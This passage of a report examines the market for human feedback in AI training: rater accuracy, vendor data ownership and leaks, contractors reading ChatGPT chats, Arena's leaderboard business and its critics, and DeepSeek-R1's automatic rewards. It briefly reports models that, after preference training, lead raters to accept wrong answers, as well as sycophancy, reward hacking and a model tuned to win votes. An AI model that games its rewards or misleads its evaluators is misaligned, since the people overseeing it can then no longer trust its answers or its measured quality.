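which gives a q of about 0.84. Each rater would then be wrong about one time in six. A majority vote of three raters would be right about 93% of the time, at three times the price. But some disagreements are about taste, and a vote on those only records which preference is more common in the group.

Voting also does not help when raters share a bias, such as favoring answers that open well. Lambert mentions the researcher John Schulman's question of whether the person who writes a prompt should judge the answers, since that person may favor answers that agree with them. In the 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, people with only a few minutes per answer judged a model's answers before and after it was trained on human preferences. After training, the share of wrong answers they accepted as correct rose by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming.

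Experts make fewer mistakes on hard questions, but they still make many. On GPQA, a 2023 test of graduate-level science questions with four options each, people who had or were studying for a PhD in the relevant field scored 65%. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, even though they could search the web and spent over half an hour per question on average. Judging an answer is often easier than producing one, which is what GPQA tested, but a rater who can score no better than 34% will struggle to spot a subtle error in a confidently worded reply. Paying for an expert therefore makes sense in such fields, though a single expert's verdict is still weak evidence.

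### Who owns a paid judgment

In the United States, an employer normally owns what its employees write, but a freelancer usually keeps the copyright unless a written contract transfers it. A vendor therefore needs its contractors to assign their rights before it can pass them to a laboratory. Copyright matters most for corrected answers and rubrics, which contain original writing. It probably doesn't protect bare comparisons, so the laboratory relies on confidentiality clauses and secrecy for those.

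Suppose a radiologist spends a day writing a rubric for answers about chest X-rays and assigns the rights to a laboratory. The radiologist cannot then sell the same text to another laboratory, and the confidentiality clause may forbid discussing the project at all. But the radiologist still knows how to read an X-ray, and can normally write a new rubric for a competitor unless the contract rules out such work.

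A vendor can sell the same work twice unless the first buyer paid for exclusive rights, which a laboratory that commissions data will usually want. A vendor that produces data with its own money can license it to several customers, and Mercor's website lists "off-the-shelf data" among its products. Such data should cost each buyer less, but it gives none of them an advantage over the others.

Vendors can also reuse what they learn and offer the same skilled raters to other customers, even though each dataset may be exclusive to one buyer. Mercor serves both AI laboratories and ordinary businesses. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, says in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that both draw on the same experts and methods, and that "what we learn on one side makes us better on the other". The same workforce can serve rival countries too. The six largest Chinese laboratories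 spend about $500 million a year with US data-labelling firms, according to a Forbes estimate in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*.

A former employer may also have a claim. Sacra describes Mercor as a way for laboratories to learn from former employees of banks, consultancies and law firms that would not share their own records. According to *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*, Foody said that Mercor tells contractors not to upload documents from earlier jobs, but acknowledged that "there are things that happen". If a banker rebuilt a former employer's valuation model from memory, Mercor could not easily tell whether the banker was using a general skill or disclosing a trade secret.

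### What vendors know about laboratories

A vendor's records also reveal what its customers are working on. A large order for rubrics on tax law, for example, suggests that a laboratory's model is weak at tax law and that the laboratory plans to fix this. Scale's customers therefore had reason to care who owned it. In June 2025, Meta bought 49% of Scale for $14.3 billion and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang. Customers reportedly stopped working with Scale that month (SiliconANGLE, 2025), including OpenAI and Google (Forward Future, 2025).

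Mercor probably benefited. Its annualised revenue rose from $100 million in March 2025 to over $450 million by September, though demand for experts was growing anyway. The customers' concern was similar to the one OpenAI later had about Cursor. But the customers could leave more easily than Cursor's users could replace OpenAI's models, because other vendors offered much the same service.

Changing vendors did not remove the risk of a leak. In March 2026, hackers got into Mercor's systems through an attack linked to LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects software to AI models, and claimed to have taken four terabytes of data. Meta, by then a Mercor customer, paused all its work with the company and had not resumed it by July, according to 茄子. Five contractors sued over the exposure of their personal data. The hackers may also have obtained details of how laboratories train their models,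 which would be more useful to a competitor than a few thousand comparisons.

TechCrunch's *AI training startup Mercor eyes $10B+ valuation on $450 million run rate* reports that Scale sued Mercor, alleging that a former Scale employee who joined Mercor had stolen more than 100 confidential documents, including some on customer strategies. Scale later dropped the case permanently.

A smaller leak at Surge in July 2025 exposed a spreadsheet listing the websites contractors could and could not use. Anthropic said it had never approved the list, according to AI CERTs. A laboratory may therefore not know all the instructions given to the contractors whose data it buys.

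### Contractors who read ChatGPT conversations

Some paid raters judge conversations that real users had with a chatbot. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reports that hundreds of OpenAI contractors read ChatGPT conversations, sometimes in full, and rate and criticise the replies. Leaked documents show that part of the aim is to make ChatGPT less sycophantic and stop it presenting itself as human. OpenAI had blamed the sycophancy partly on users' free ratings, and is now paying for judgments that may correct it.

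The contractors do not see usernames, and OpenAI first removes personal details with a model called Privacy Filter, but the company acknowledged that some sensitive information gets through. Contractors can also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes indicates where the person lives, according to Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*. A year earlier, Shibu (2025) reported in *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users’ Personal Data, Including Selfies* that contractors reviewing Meta AI chats saw phone numbers, email addresses and, according to two workers, selfies.

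Cox asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. OpenAI did not answer until after the article appeared, when it pointed to a help page. Anthropic said it also uses human reviewers, but only for users who have turned on the relevant setting. Google displays a notice in Gemini that people review some saved chats.

In the European Union, a company that collects personal data from people must tell them who will receive it. The EU's Court of Justice held in September 2025 that this duty applies when an organisation collects the data, whether or not the recipient can identify anyone. The case concerned an EU agency that had collected comments from a failed bank's shareholders and creditors, replaced their names with codes, and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The agency comes under separate privacy rules, but on this point they closely match the GDPR.

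By the same reasoning, OpenAI cannot avoid the duty by removing usernames before contractors see a chat. But the GDPR lets companies name categories of recipients, so OpenAI could argue that a general reference to "service providers" is enough. Few users would understand from those words that a stranger might read their conversation. One person who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably don't know people read their chats, and would not imagine a contractor analysing them.

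### Feedback as labour

Users and contractors both supply feedback data, but only contractors get paid. *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), by the technologist Jaron Lanier, the economist Glen Weyl and three co-authors, argues that companies should treat people's data as work. It says that collecting data without paying for it gives people no reason to provide better data and leaves the gains with a few large companies. It suggests that organisations like trade unions could bargain on behalf of the people who supply the data.

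The main objection to paying users for feedback is that one person's contribution is worth very little. If 500 people each supply 200 comparisons for a reward model and one leaves, the developer loses 0.2% of the data and the model barely changes. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, so even if OpenAI shared out $1 billion a year, about what a major laboratory spends on human data, each user would get around $1.10 a year. Payment would also attract people who click at random to collect the money.

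This objection is weaker for a group. If all 500 people leave, the developer has no reward model, which is a far greater loss than 500 times the loss from one departure. Collective bargaining could win them some of that value. The case for bargaining is strongest for paid raters, who have complaints that a union could take up. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* covers low wages, unpaid training and time spent waiting for tasks, and unclear standards for judging the work. For ordinary chat users, who get a useful service in return and would receive only a dollar or so, control over how a company uses their data probably matters more than payment.

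Raters' legal status makes organising difficult. A former rater wrote in The Spinoff that data workers were in many ways treated like employees but did not get the same protections. In the United States, independent contractors have no federal right to bargain collectively, and they may break antitrust law if they agree on prices among themselves. The European Commission's 2022 guidelines, by contrast, let self-employed people bargain together in some cases, such as when they work much as employees do.

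Laboratories would keep the judgments they already hold during a strike, but those that rely on comparisons would soon need new ones, because comparisons go out of date as models change. Experts who write rubrics would have less leverage once they deliver them, because a laboratory can keep using a good rubric without their help. They would do better to negotiate before they start, perhaps for a fee each time a laboratory trains a new model on their work.

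## Arena's business in public votes

Arena is a website where people compare answers from AI models and vote for the better one. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, then became a company called LMArena and later shortened its name to Arena. Millions of visitors vote without pay in return for free use of the models. AI companies pay Arena to learn how their models do in these votes, so it competes with vendors like Mercor, which pay people for their judgments.

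### How votes become a ranking

A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie. Arena's *FAQ* explains that the site then reveals the models' names and selects a new pair. Only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking. Visitors can also choose which models to use. Arena collects the prompts from these chats for research but leaves any votes from them out of the ranking.

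To turn votes into scores, Arena uses the Bradley-Terry formula that developers use for reward models, but estimates one score for each AI model instead of one for each answer. It puts the scores on a scale borrowed from chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. If S(A) and S(B) are the scores of two models, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((S(B) − S(A))/400))

If model A wins 640 of 1,000 votes against model B, A is rated about 100 points higher, because a 100-point lead corresponds to a 64% chance of winning. If B beats model C equally often, A is about 200 points ahead of C, and the formula predicts that A would win 76% of votes against C, even if nobody has compared the two. This lets Arena rank hundreds of models without testing every pair. But if people mostly compared A and B on essays, and B and C on code, the 76% could be badly wrong.

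Arena also adjusts the scores for style. If longer answers tend to win regardless of which model writes them, Arena can attribute part of the win to length. This works only for features a program can measure, such as length and formatting. Flattery, which made OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o misleading, is much harder to measure.

### From research project to company

Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang built Chatbot Arena with grants and donations, according to TechCrunch's *LMArena lands $1.7B valuation four months after launching its product*. When the project became a company, LMArena said it had not "fully worked out the business model", but expected AI companies to want neutral evaluations. It began selling evaluations in September 2025. LMArena's *AI Evaluations* describes the customers as businesses, AI laboratories and developers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have supplied models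 for visitors to compare, but that does not mean they pay for evaluations.

In January 2026, LMArena raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion. Roof and Drew report in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* that this was nearly triple its valuation in May 2025. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that the Series B, in October, valued the company at $3.1 billion, and that annualised revenue had grown from $30 million in January to more than $100 million. The October valuation was at most 31 times annualised revenue, about the same multiple as SpaceX's original offer for Cursor.

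The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that Arena's revenue had already reached $100 million by June, but that customers pay for what they use and have no recurring commitment. This revenue is less secure than a subscription business's because a laboratory might spend heavily before releasing a model and very little afterwards.

### What a laboratory can get

The public ranking is open to any developer whose model is publicly available. Under Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a model needs at least 1,000 votes, and the developer can't stop the test once it has begun.

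Developers can also test unreleased models under codenames. Arena reports the results privately, and a score becomes public only if the developer releases that model. Arena gives the developer conversation data from the test to help improve the model. The original policy, written by the research group then running the site, limited sharing to samples of up to 20% of the votes (LMSYS, 2024). The 2026 policy sets no limit and refers to conversations, so it is unclear how much Arena now shares and whether that includes votes.

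The paid service, AI Evaluations, provides detailed analysis, representative samples of feedback and guaranteed delivery times, according to TestingCatalog's *LMArena launches AI Evaluations for enterprises and teams*. Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* reports that laboratories pay based on the number of battles (comparisons between two models), votes and prompts they use. They buy an evaluation with samples of feedback, not a copy of Arena's whole vote log.

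A developer also receives visitors' prompts directly when its own servers answer them, but it doesn't see the rival model's answers or the votes. The prompts show what people ask for, and follow-up messages may contain complaints, but the developer still needs Arena's vote data to know which answer won.

### What voters agree to

Arena is fairly open about sharing its users' data. uStack's *Arena AI* reports that Arena tells visitors it will disclose their conversations and certain personal information to AI providers, and may make them public. In its FAQ, Arena promises to de-identify any data it shares publicly or with a developer working to improve AI.

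Arena's *Privacy Policy* allows it to share more with developers, including prompts, votes and "other personal information", to help them develop products. Arena says it does not necessarily control what they do with this information. The difference may be partly because developers need live prompts to produce answers. Two companies may therefore receive any private details in a prompt before Arena prepares a de-identified dataset.

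Under Arena's *Terms of Use Agreement*, visitors own their prompts and the answers they receive, but a separate clause forbids them to sell or license the answers. Arena receives a permanent, irrevocable licence to earn revenue from both, and it can transfer or sublicense that licence. The definition of content does not mention votes, but it includes "any information, data" that a visitor shares, which probably covers them. The terms also forbid anyone to pay for votes or accept payment for them, which protects the ranking from bribery.

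Arena's revenue depends on visitors' judgments, but the company says it does not "sell" personal information as US state privacy laws define the word. Both can be true, because these laws generally do not cover de-identified data, and California's definition of a sale excludes disclosures that a person directs a company to make. Under Arena's privacy policy, visitors who use a developer's model "direct" Arena to disclose their data to that developer.

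### What Arena has released

Arena has published several datasets, including these three:

| Dataset | Size | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena Conversations | 33,000 comparisons with votes | Prompts under CC BY 4.0, which allows commercial use with credit; answers under CC BY-NC 4.0, which does not |
| Arena Human Preference 100K | About 100,000 comparisons with votes | Prompts under CC BY 4.0; answers under each model developer's terms |
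| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1 million chats | Custom licence that forbids passing copies on |

Arena has also released a log of about 1.9 million votes without the prompts. Researchers can use the log to check the ranking, but not to train a reward model, which needs the text that people judged. The answers in the 100K set may still be subject to clauses that restrict their use in training competing models, so a company that trains on them has to check the terms of many developers.

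These releases are a small part of the data Arena holds. TestingCatalog reports that Arena had recorded more than 250 million conversations when it launched AI Evaluations, so the one million in LMSYS-Chat-1M would be about 0.4% of the total.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

Singh, Nan and colleagues published the most detailed criticism of Arena, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, in April 2025. They examined 2 million battles involving 243 models and argued that a few large companies had received far more tests and data than everyone else. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. This gave them a motive to criticise the site, but also let them run experiments on it.

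Researchers collected battles from January to March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. From the answers, they identified 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories. The counts are approximate because models' answers about who made them are sometimes wrong.

A developer that tests many versions and publishes only the best can gain by finding a version that voters prefer or one that was lucky. To measure luck, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. By Arena's formula, a 38-point lead means winning only about 55% of votes, so small differences in vote share can move a model several places.

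Access to data was also unequal. "The Leaderboard Illusion" estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, together received 29.7%. Some companies' models appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, against 3.3% for the start-up Reka. Private tests increased a developer's share further. When Cohere ran three versions instead of one, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

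Recent prompts are useful partly because people repeat them. In the data Cohere received, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. A developer with December's prompts could prepare its model for some of January's.

To test how much training on Arena data helps a model, the team trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate example answers, changing only the share of examples that came from Arena. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, using GPT-4o to judge the answers. They also tested each copy's general knowledge with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions.

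| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while general knowledge scores fell slightly. This is good evidence that Arena data helps with Arena-style prompts, but not on every other kind of test. It is weaker evidence for the value of votes, because the experiment did not compare the same prompts and answers with and without them. Much of the gain may have come from practising on similar questions.

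### Arena's reply

LMArena disputed most of these findings in *Our Response to ‘The Leaderboard Illusion’ Writeup*. It correctly pointed out that the 112% gain came from ArenaHard, a fixed test with an AI judge, not from votes on the site, although Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard's rankings closely match Arena's. LMArena was also right that the scores of the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, but a developer who can publish the luckier score still benefits.

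The two sides disagreed most about the size of that benefit. Singh and colleagues report their simulation's results inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. In its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena objects that the simulation mixed luck with real differences between models, and argues that helping a developer find its best model is part of a benchmark's job. In LMArena's own simulation, the effect of luck was about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and it shrank as new votes arrived.

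LMArena's estimate of luck seems plausible. The identical copies had margins of error of about 21 points, so the best of 27 such copies would score roughly 20 points too high on average. Four times as many votes would halve the error. But fresh votes don't remove the other advantage of private testing, which is that a developer can learn which version Arena's voters like most.

LMArena also said that open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard, not 8.8%. Most of this disagreement is about definitions, because the lower figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding the paper's estimates for open-weight models raises it to 38.6%.

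On fairness, LMArena said that any developer could submit as many versions as its capacity allowed, and that its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024. However, it promised to state explicitly that developers could test several versions, which suggests the earlier rules had not made this clear. LMArena later added this statement to its *Leaderboard Policy*.

Arena now lists retired models publicly, after Singh and colleagues found that 205 models had almost stopped appearing while only 47 were officially retired. If Arena tested a model anonymously, it also marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. It has not adopted two of the critics' main proposals, to publish the score of every version tested and to set a fixed limit on private versions.

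*How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?* (Dominguez-Olmedo, 2025) proposed releasing all of Arena's data. This would give small developers the same training material as large ones. It would also make the privacy problem much worse and leave Arena with less to sell, although laboratories would still need Arena to test unreleased models.

### What free votes are worth

Simple comparisons are not scarce. Sacra counts 5 million people who judge answers on Arena for free, while Mercor charges laboratories $60 to $200 an hour for professionals. Sacra estimates in *Design Arena* that a rival voting site reached $60 million in annualised revenue about a year after launching with 3,000 users. Such fast growth means volunteers are probably not very hard to find.

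Some laboratories that use Arena have hundreds of millions of users of their own, but these users can't easily provide a blind comparison with competitors' models, especially before a release. Arena's independence also makes its results more convincing than a company's announcement that its own model won. Laboratories may therefore be paying partly for publicity or for help in climbing the ranking, so Arena's revenue is a poor measure of what its votes add to training.

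Meta's Llama 4 shows how a developer can tune a model to win votes. One version of its Maverick model reached second place on LMArena in April 2025, but users were confused because they did not find it that good, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena added the publicly released version and published more than 2,000 of the battles. The Decoder reported that the researcher Andrej Karpathy also became suspicious of the ranking when a Gemini model came first by a wide margin but did worse in his own use.

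*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that such rankings measure how persuasive answers are to typical users on typical questions. This criticism is too dismissive, since people can often tell a useful answer from a useless one, but it identifies a real weakness. Arena gives a radiologist's vote on an X-ray question the same weight as anyone else's, and it doesn't require voters to check the answer.

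The voters also differ from users in general. Singh and colleagues describe them as leaning towards developers, and cite a sample of 33,000 conversations that includes dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer. The range of languages has widened, with English falling from over 80% of prompts to nearly 50% between April 2023 and January 2025. A bank choosing a model for its customers would still learn more from a smaller number of votes by those customers than from Arena's votes.

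Arena has begun to measure factual accuracy and how well agents complete tasks, as well as preference. Volunteers may be less help in judging long tasks. A volunteer can compare two poems in a minute, but comparing two agents' changes to a large codebase could take an afternoon, and few people will do that in return for free use of a chatbot.

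## DeepSeek-R1 and training without human ratings

The best argument against the claim that human feedback is scarce is that developers may need much less of it. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released two models, R1-Zero and R1. R1-Zero learned to solve hard problems in mathematics and programming without any human ratings, because a program could check its answers. For work that a program can't check, developers increasingly ask a model to judge the answers against written instructions. If these two methods could cover every kind of task, records of users' reactions would lose most of their value, even to a company with exclusive access to them.

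### How R1-Zero learned from checked answers

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters. They skipped the usual stage in which a model imitates good answers, because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried. They gave the model a short instruction to write out its reasoning and then its answer, and trained it using only rewards.

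A program gave one reward for a correct answer and another for the right format. For math problems, it compared the model's final answer with the known one. For programming problems, it ran the model's code on test cases.

For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. The program then calculated an "advantage" for each one by comparing it with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

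The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards are spread. Suppose the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, and 6 numbers are both, so the answer is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. The table shows what would happen with a group of four answers, ignoring the format reward.

| Model's answer | How the model reached it | Reward | Advantage |
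|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | Counted the 6 shared numbers twice | 0 | −0.58 |
| 47 | Subtracted the 6 shared numbers once | 1 | +1.73 |
| 53 | Counted the 6 shared numbers twice | 0 | −0.58 |
| 41 | Subtracted the 6 shared numbers twice | 0 | −0.58 |

The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct answer's advantage is 0.75 / 0.43, or about 1.73. Training makes the whole text of the second answer more likely, including the step that subtracts the shared numbers, and makes the other three less likely. Nobody has to explain the overlap or write out a solution.

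If all four answers were right, or all four wrong, every reward would equal the average and the model would learn nothing from the question. A developer therefore needs questions that the model gets right only some of the time. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives more weight to a rare success, so one correct answer among 16 has an advantage of about 3.9.

The program checks the answer but not the reasoning, so it sometimes rewards lucky guesses. DeepSeek's training data included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options. If the model guessed on a question with four options, about 4 of its 16 answers would earn the full reward. This should do limited harm over thousands of questions, because good reasoning succeeds more often than guessing. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to verify.

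The method makes judgments very cheap. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers in each, or about 5.3 million answers. Having people judge all of them would cost about $24 million at $4.60 each, the price in the earlier example of a general rater who spends ten minutes on a chat. Guo and colleagues estimate that the computing for R1-Zero cost $202,000, not counting the base model. In practice, a developer would collect far fewer human judgments and train a reward model on them. DeepSeek avoided reward models for reasoning because it had found them vulnerable to reward hacking in large training runs.

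### R1-Zero's results in mathematics

DeepSeek tracked R1-Zero's progress on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American math competition for high school students. The model's average score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, or from about 5 problems to about 23. When the team took the model's most common answer from 64 attempts at each problem, the score reached 86.7%, or 26 problems. Both final scores were higher than the average human competitor's.

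The model also learned to write longer solutions and to check its work. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common during training. Nobody had shown the model examples of this behaviour or rewarded it directly.

R1-Zero still depended on human data, because its base model had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens that included a large amount of human-written mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues think this text enabled the model to produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could select the best. They also found that some web pages in the training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, which had themselves learned from human raters. R1-Zero is therefore good evidence that a developer can teach a model to reason without collecting new ratings, but not that a model can learn to reason without human data.

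### Where people came back in the full R1

R1-Zero was a poor assistant. Its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and its training had not covered tasks such as writing. To fix these problems, DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model in several stages and brought back human work at three points.

First, annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more natural, conversational style. A language model rewrote thousands more using these as examples, and people checked the results. R1 learned to imitate this style before its reinforcement learning began.

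Later, DeepSeek trained R1 on about 800,000 further examples. About 600,000 were reasoning problems, for which DeepSeek kept only the solutions it judged correct. The other 200,000 covered tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions. DeepSeek reused some of these from an earlier model, V3, and had annotators verify the model-written reasoning that accompanied them.

Finally, DeepSeek added rewards for helpfulness and safety. It trained the safety reward model on answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labelled "safe" or "unsafe" under written guidelines. For helpfulness, it used 66,000 pairs of answers judged by V3 instead of human raters. V3 judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear winner. People still supplied the prompts, which came from public datasets or from users who had agreed to share their data.

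The table compares R1-Zero with R1 before and after its last round of reinforcement learning, which included these rewards.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 before the last round | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024: competition mathematics | 77.9 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science | 75.8 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| IFEval: following instructions | 46.6 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0: general requests, AI judge | 24.7 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
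| ArenaHard: difficult prompts, AI judge | 53.6 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

After the extra training, R1 was barely better than R1-Zero at mathematics and scored lower on science, but it was far better at following instructions and handling general requests. This is roughly what you would expect if automatic checks can teach a model to solve problems, but examples and preferences are needed to make it useful to talk to.

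The last two rows probably exaggerate the improvement. V3 judged pairs of answers using the same form of prompt as ArenaHard, so R1's training closely matched the test. Human votes provide more independent support. On January 24, 2025, R1 tied for first place with models from OpenAI and Google in Chatbot Arena's style-adjusted ranking.

Training too long on the helpfulness reward also led to a familiar problem, in which the reward kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards in only the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps.

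### How far automatic checks have gone

R1's scores are now only of historical interest. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Astra also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can work out unfamiliar environments, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, describes a test of 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems that might each take a world expert up to a day. Astra solved 98% of them for less than $3 each on average.

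A program can check success in all these tests, so they show how well models now do the kind of work that suits R1-Zero's method. They can't isolate how much that method contributed to the progress, because OpenAI credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together.

Developers have also widened the range of tasks they can check. DeepSeek excluded proofs in 2025, but software such as Lean can verify proofs written in a formal language. Google DeepMind had already used this kind of verification to train AlphaProof in 2024. Other developers build practice environments with automatic tests, as Cursor and SpaceXAI did for Grok 4.5 using groups of agents.

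Some AI safety research now also relies on automatic tests instead of human ratings. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic had AI agents look for ways to reduce faults such as deception and sycophancy in small models. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about 30 minutes and tested the result on a benchmark, then tried again. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

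Ordinary office work is much harder to check. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The two models named in the title ranked highest on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

### Judging answers against written principles

AI feedback extends training to tasks that have no known answer. Anthropic introduced a well-known version in *Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., 2022). The researchers wanted to train a model to avoid harmful answers without having people label thousands of examples. They wrote 16 principles in plain language, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful answer.

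In the first stage of training, a model answered a prompt designed to provoke a harmful reply, criticised its answer using one of the principles and rewrote it. The team then trained the model to imitate the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the model wrote two answers to each prompt, and another model judged which better followed a randomly chosen principle.

Suppose someone asks how to get into a neighbour's wifi. One answer gives instructions, and the other explains why this is wrong and suggests asking the neighbour for access. If the judge gives the second answer a 90% chance of being better, that 90% becomes the label. Anthropic trained a reward model on about 183,000 such labels, then used it for reinforcement learning.

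But the researchers also trained the same reward model on about 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness. They replaced human labels with AI feedback only for harm, where they could state what they wanted in a few sentences.

More recent scoring guides are much more detailed. For HealthBench, a test of medical conversations that OpenAI released in 2025, 262 physicians wrote more than 48,000 criteria for 5,000 conversations. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then applied the criteria to models' answers, and its judgments matched physicians' judgments about as well as physicians' matched each other's. The physicians mainly decided what a good answer should contain, and had to do so only once per conversation.

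Written criteria can also be better than preference votes. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared how often people preferred each model's medical answers with the model's score on a safety rubric. Some of the most popular models had negative average scores for accuracy and harmlessness, while some less popular ones were much safer. The comparison is rough because the models were not all tested on the same cases, but it suggests that a developer who wants safe medical answers should buy a good rubric before more preference data.

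AI judges also need safeguards. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which tests whether models can propose research ideas that an experiment could disprove, uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to compare proposals under a fixed rubric. The judge is not told which model wrote each proposal, and none of the proposals are its own, since models may favour their own work. It judges each of the 1,200 pairs twice, with the order reversed the second time, to reveal verdicts that depend on which proposal came first. People also judge a sample for comparison.

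### Human and AI labels compared

Experiments suggest that AI labels can replace human ones for many ordinary judgments. In 2023, Lee and colleagues at Google trained two models to summarise text, one on human preferences and the other on AI preferences. People preferred the human-trained model's summaries to the starting model's 73% of the time, and the AI-trained model's 71% of the time. The team estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

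At those prices, a developer could buy more than 10,000 AI labels for the cost of 1,000 human labels. The larger set is better if the AI judge's mistakes are random, but more labels do not remove a consistent bias, which is also true of human raters.

Two later studies got better results by combining human and AI labels. *RLTHF* (2025) had a model label all the data, then sent people the examples it had probably labelled wrongly. This matched the quality of full human labelling with 6% to 7% of the human work. *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda et al., 2025) used 10,000 examples with both human and AI labels to predict which ones would benefit most from a human judge. Reward models trained on the resulting mixture did better than those trained on either kind of label alone.

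These results weaken the scarcity claim considerably. They imply that a model could have supplied most of the labels in a typical preference dataset. But they also imply that a small share of human labels contributes most of the value, and that someone has to identify them.

Counting labels can also be misleading. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) describes reward models trained on scientists' ratings of AI-generated hypotheses. If a scientist preferred hypothesis A to B and B to C, the data could also include a comparison of A with C, which added no new information. When the researchers kept such comparisons, the reward models were right on nearly 90% of the training examples but fewer than 60% of new ones. A seller could add redundant comparisons to make a dataset look larger than it is.

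### Choosing between research proposals

Research proposals are hard for AI models to judge because no program can check in advance which project will be worthwhile. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' choice in 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers.

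A model wrote the proposals, and groups of four researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, a researcher's preferences matched those of the other pair 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Afterwards, agreement rose to 68% for preferences the researchers held with strong confidence. Agreement reached 77% when the team also required a gap of at least two points between the scores.

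Because the experts' initial agreement was low, a developer who paid for quick, separate ratings of these proposals would have received labels that hardly predicted another expert's opinion. Some of the disagreements were substantive, but in others a researcher had misread the proposal. Agreement improved because the team paid for discussion and discarded the less certain labels, which presumably made each remaining label much more expensive.

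The 17-point gap makes the comparison with models look firmer than it is. Fable 5 was right on about 55 pairs, compared with 46 expected from guessing, and each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points. Unlike the models, the researchers had discussed the proposals, and the team had kept only the pairs on which people were likely to agree. Fable 5 also did better, at 69%, on a set of 74 pairs in which the two proposals addressed different questions. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap.

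Newer models have not closed this gap yet. In November 2026, Sarah Wang reran the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* and found that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. The test had only 92 pairs, so a score slightly below chance could be bad luck. Models from the same family as Astra can solve nearly all of a set of research-level physics problems, so being good at work with checkable answers does not seem to give a model this kind of judgment.

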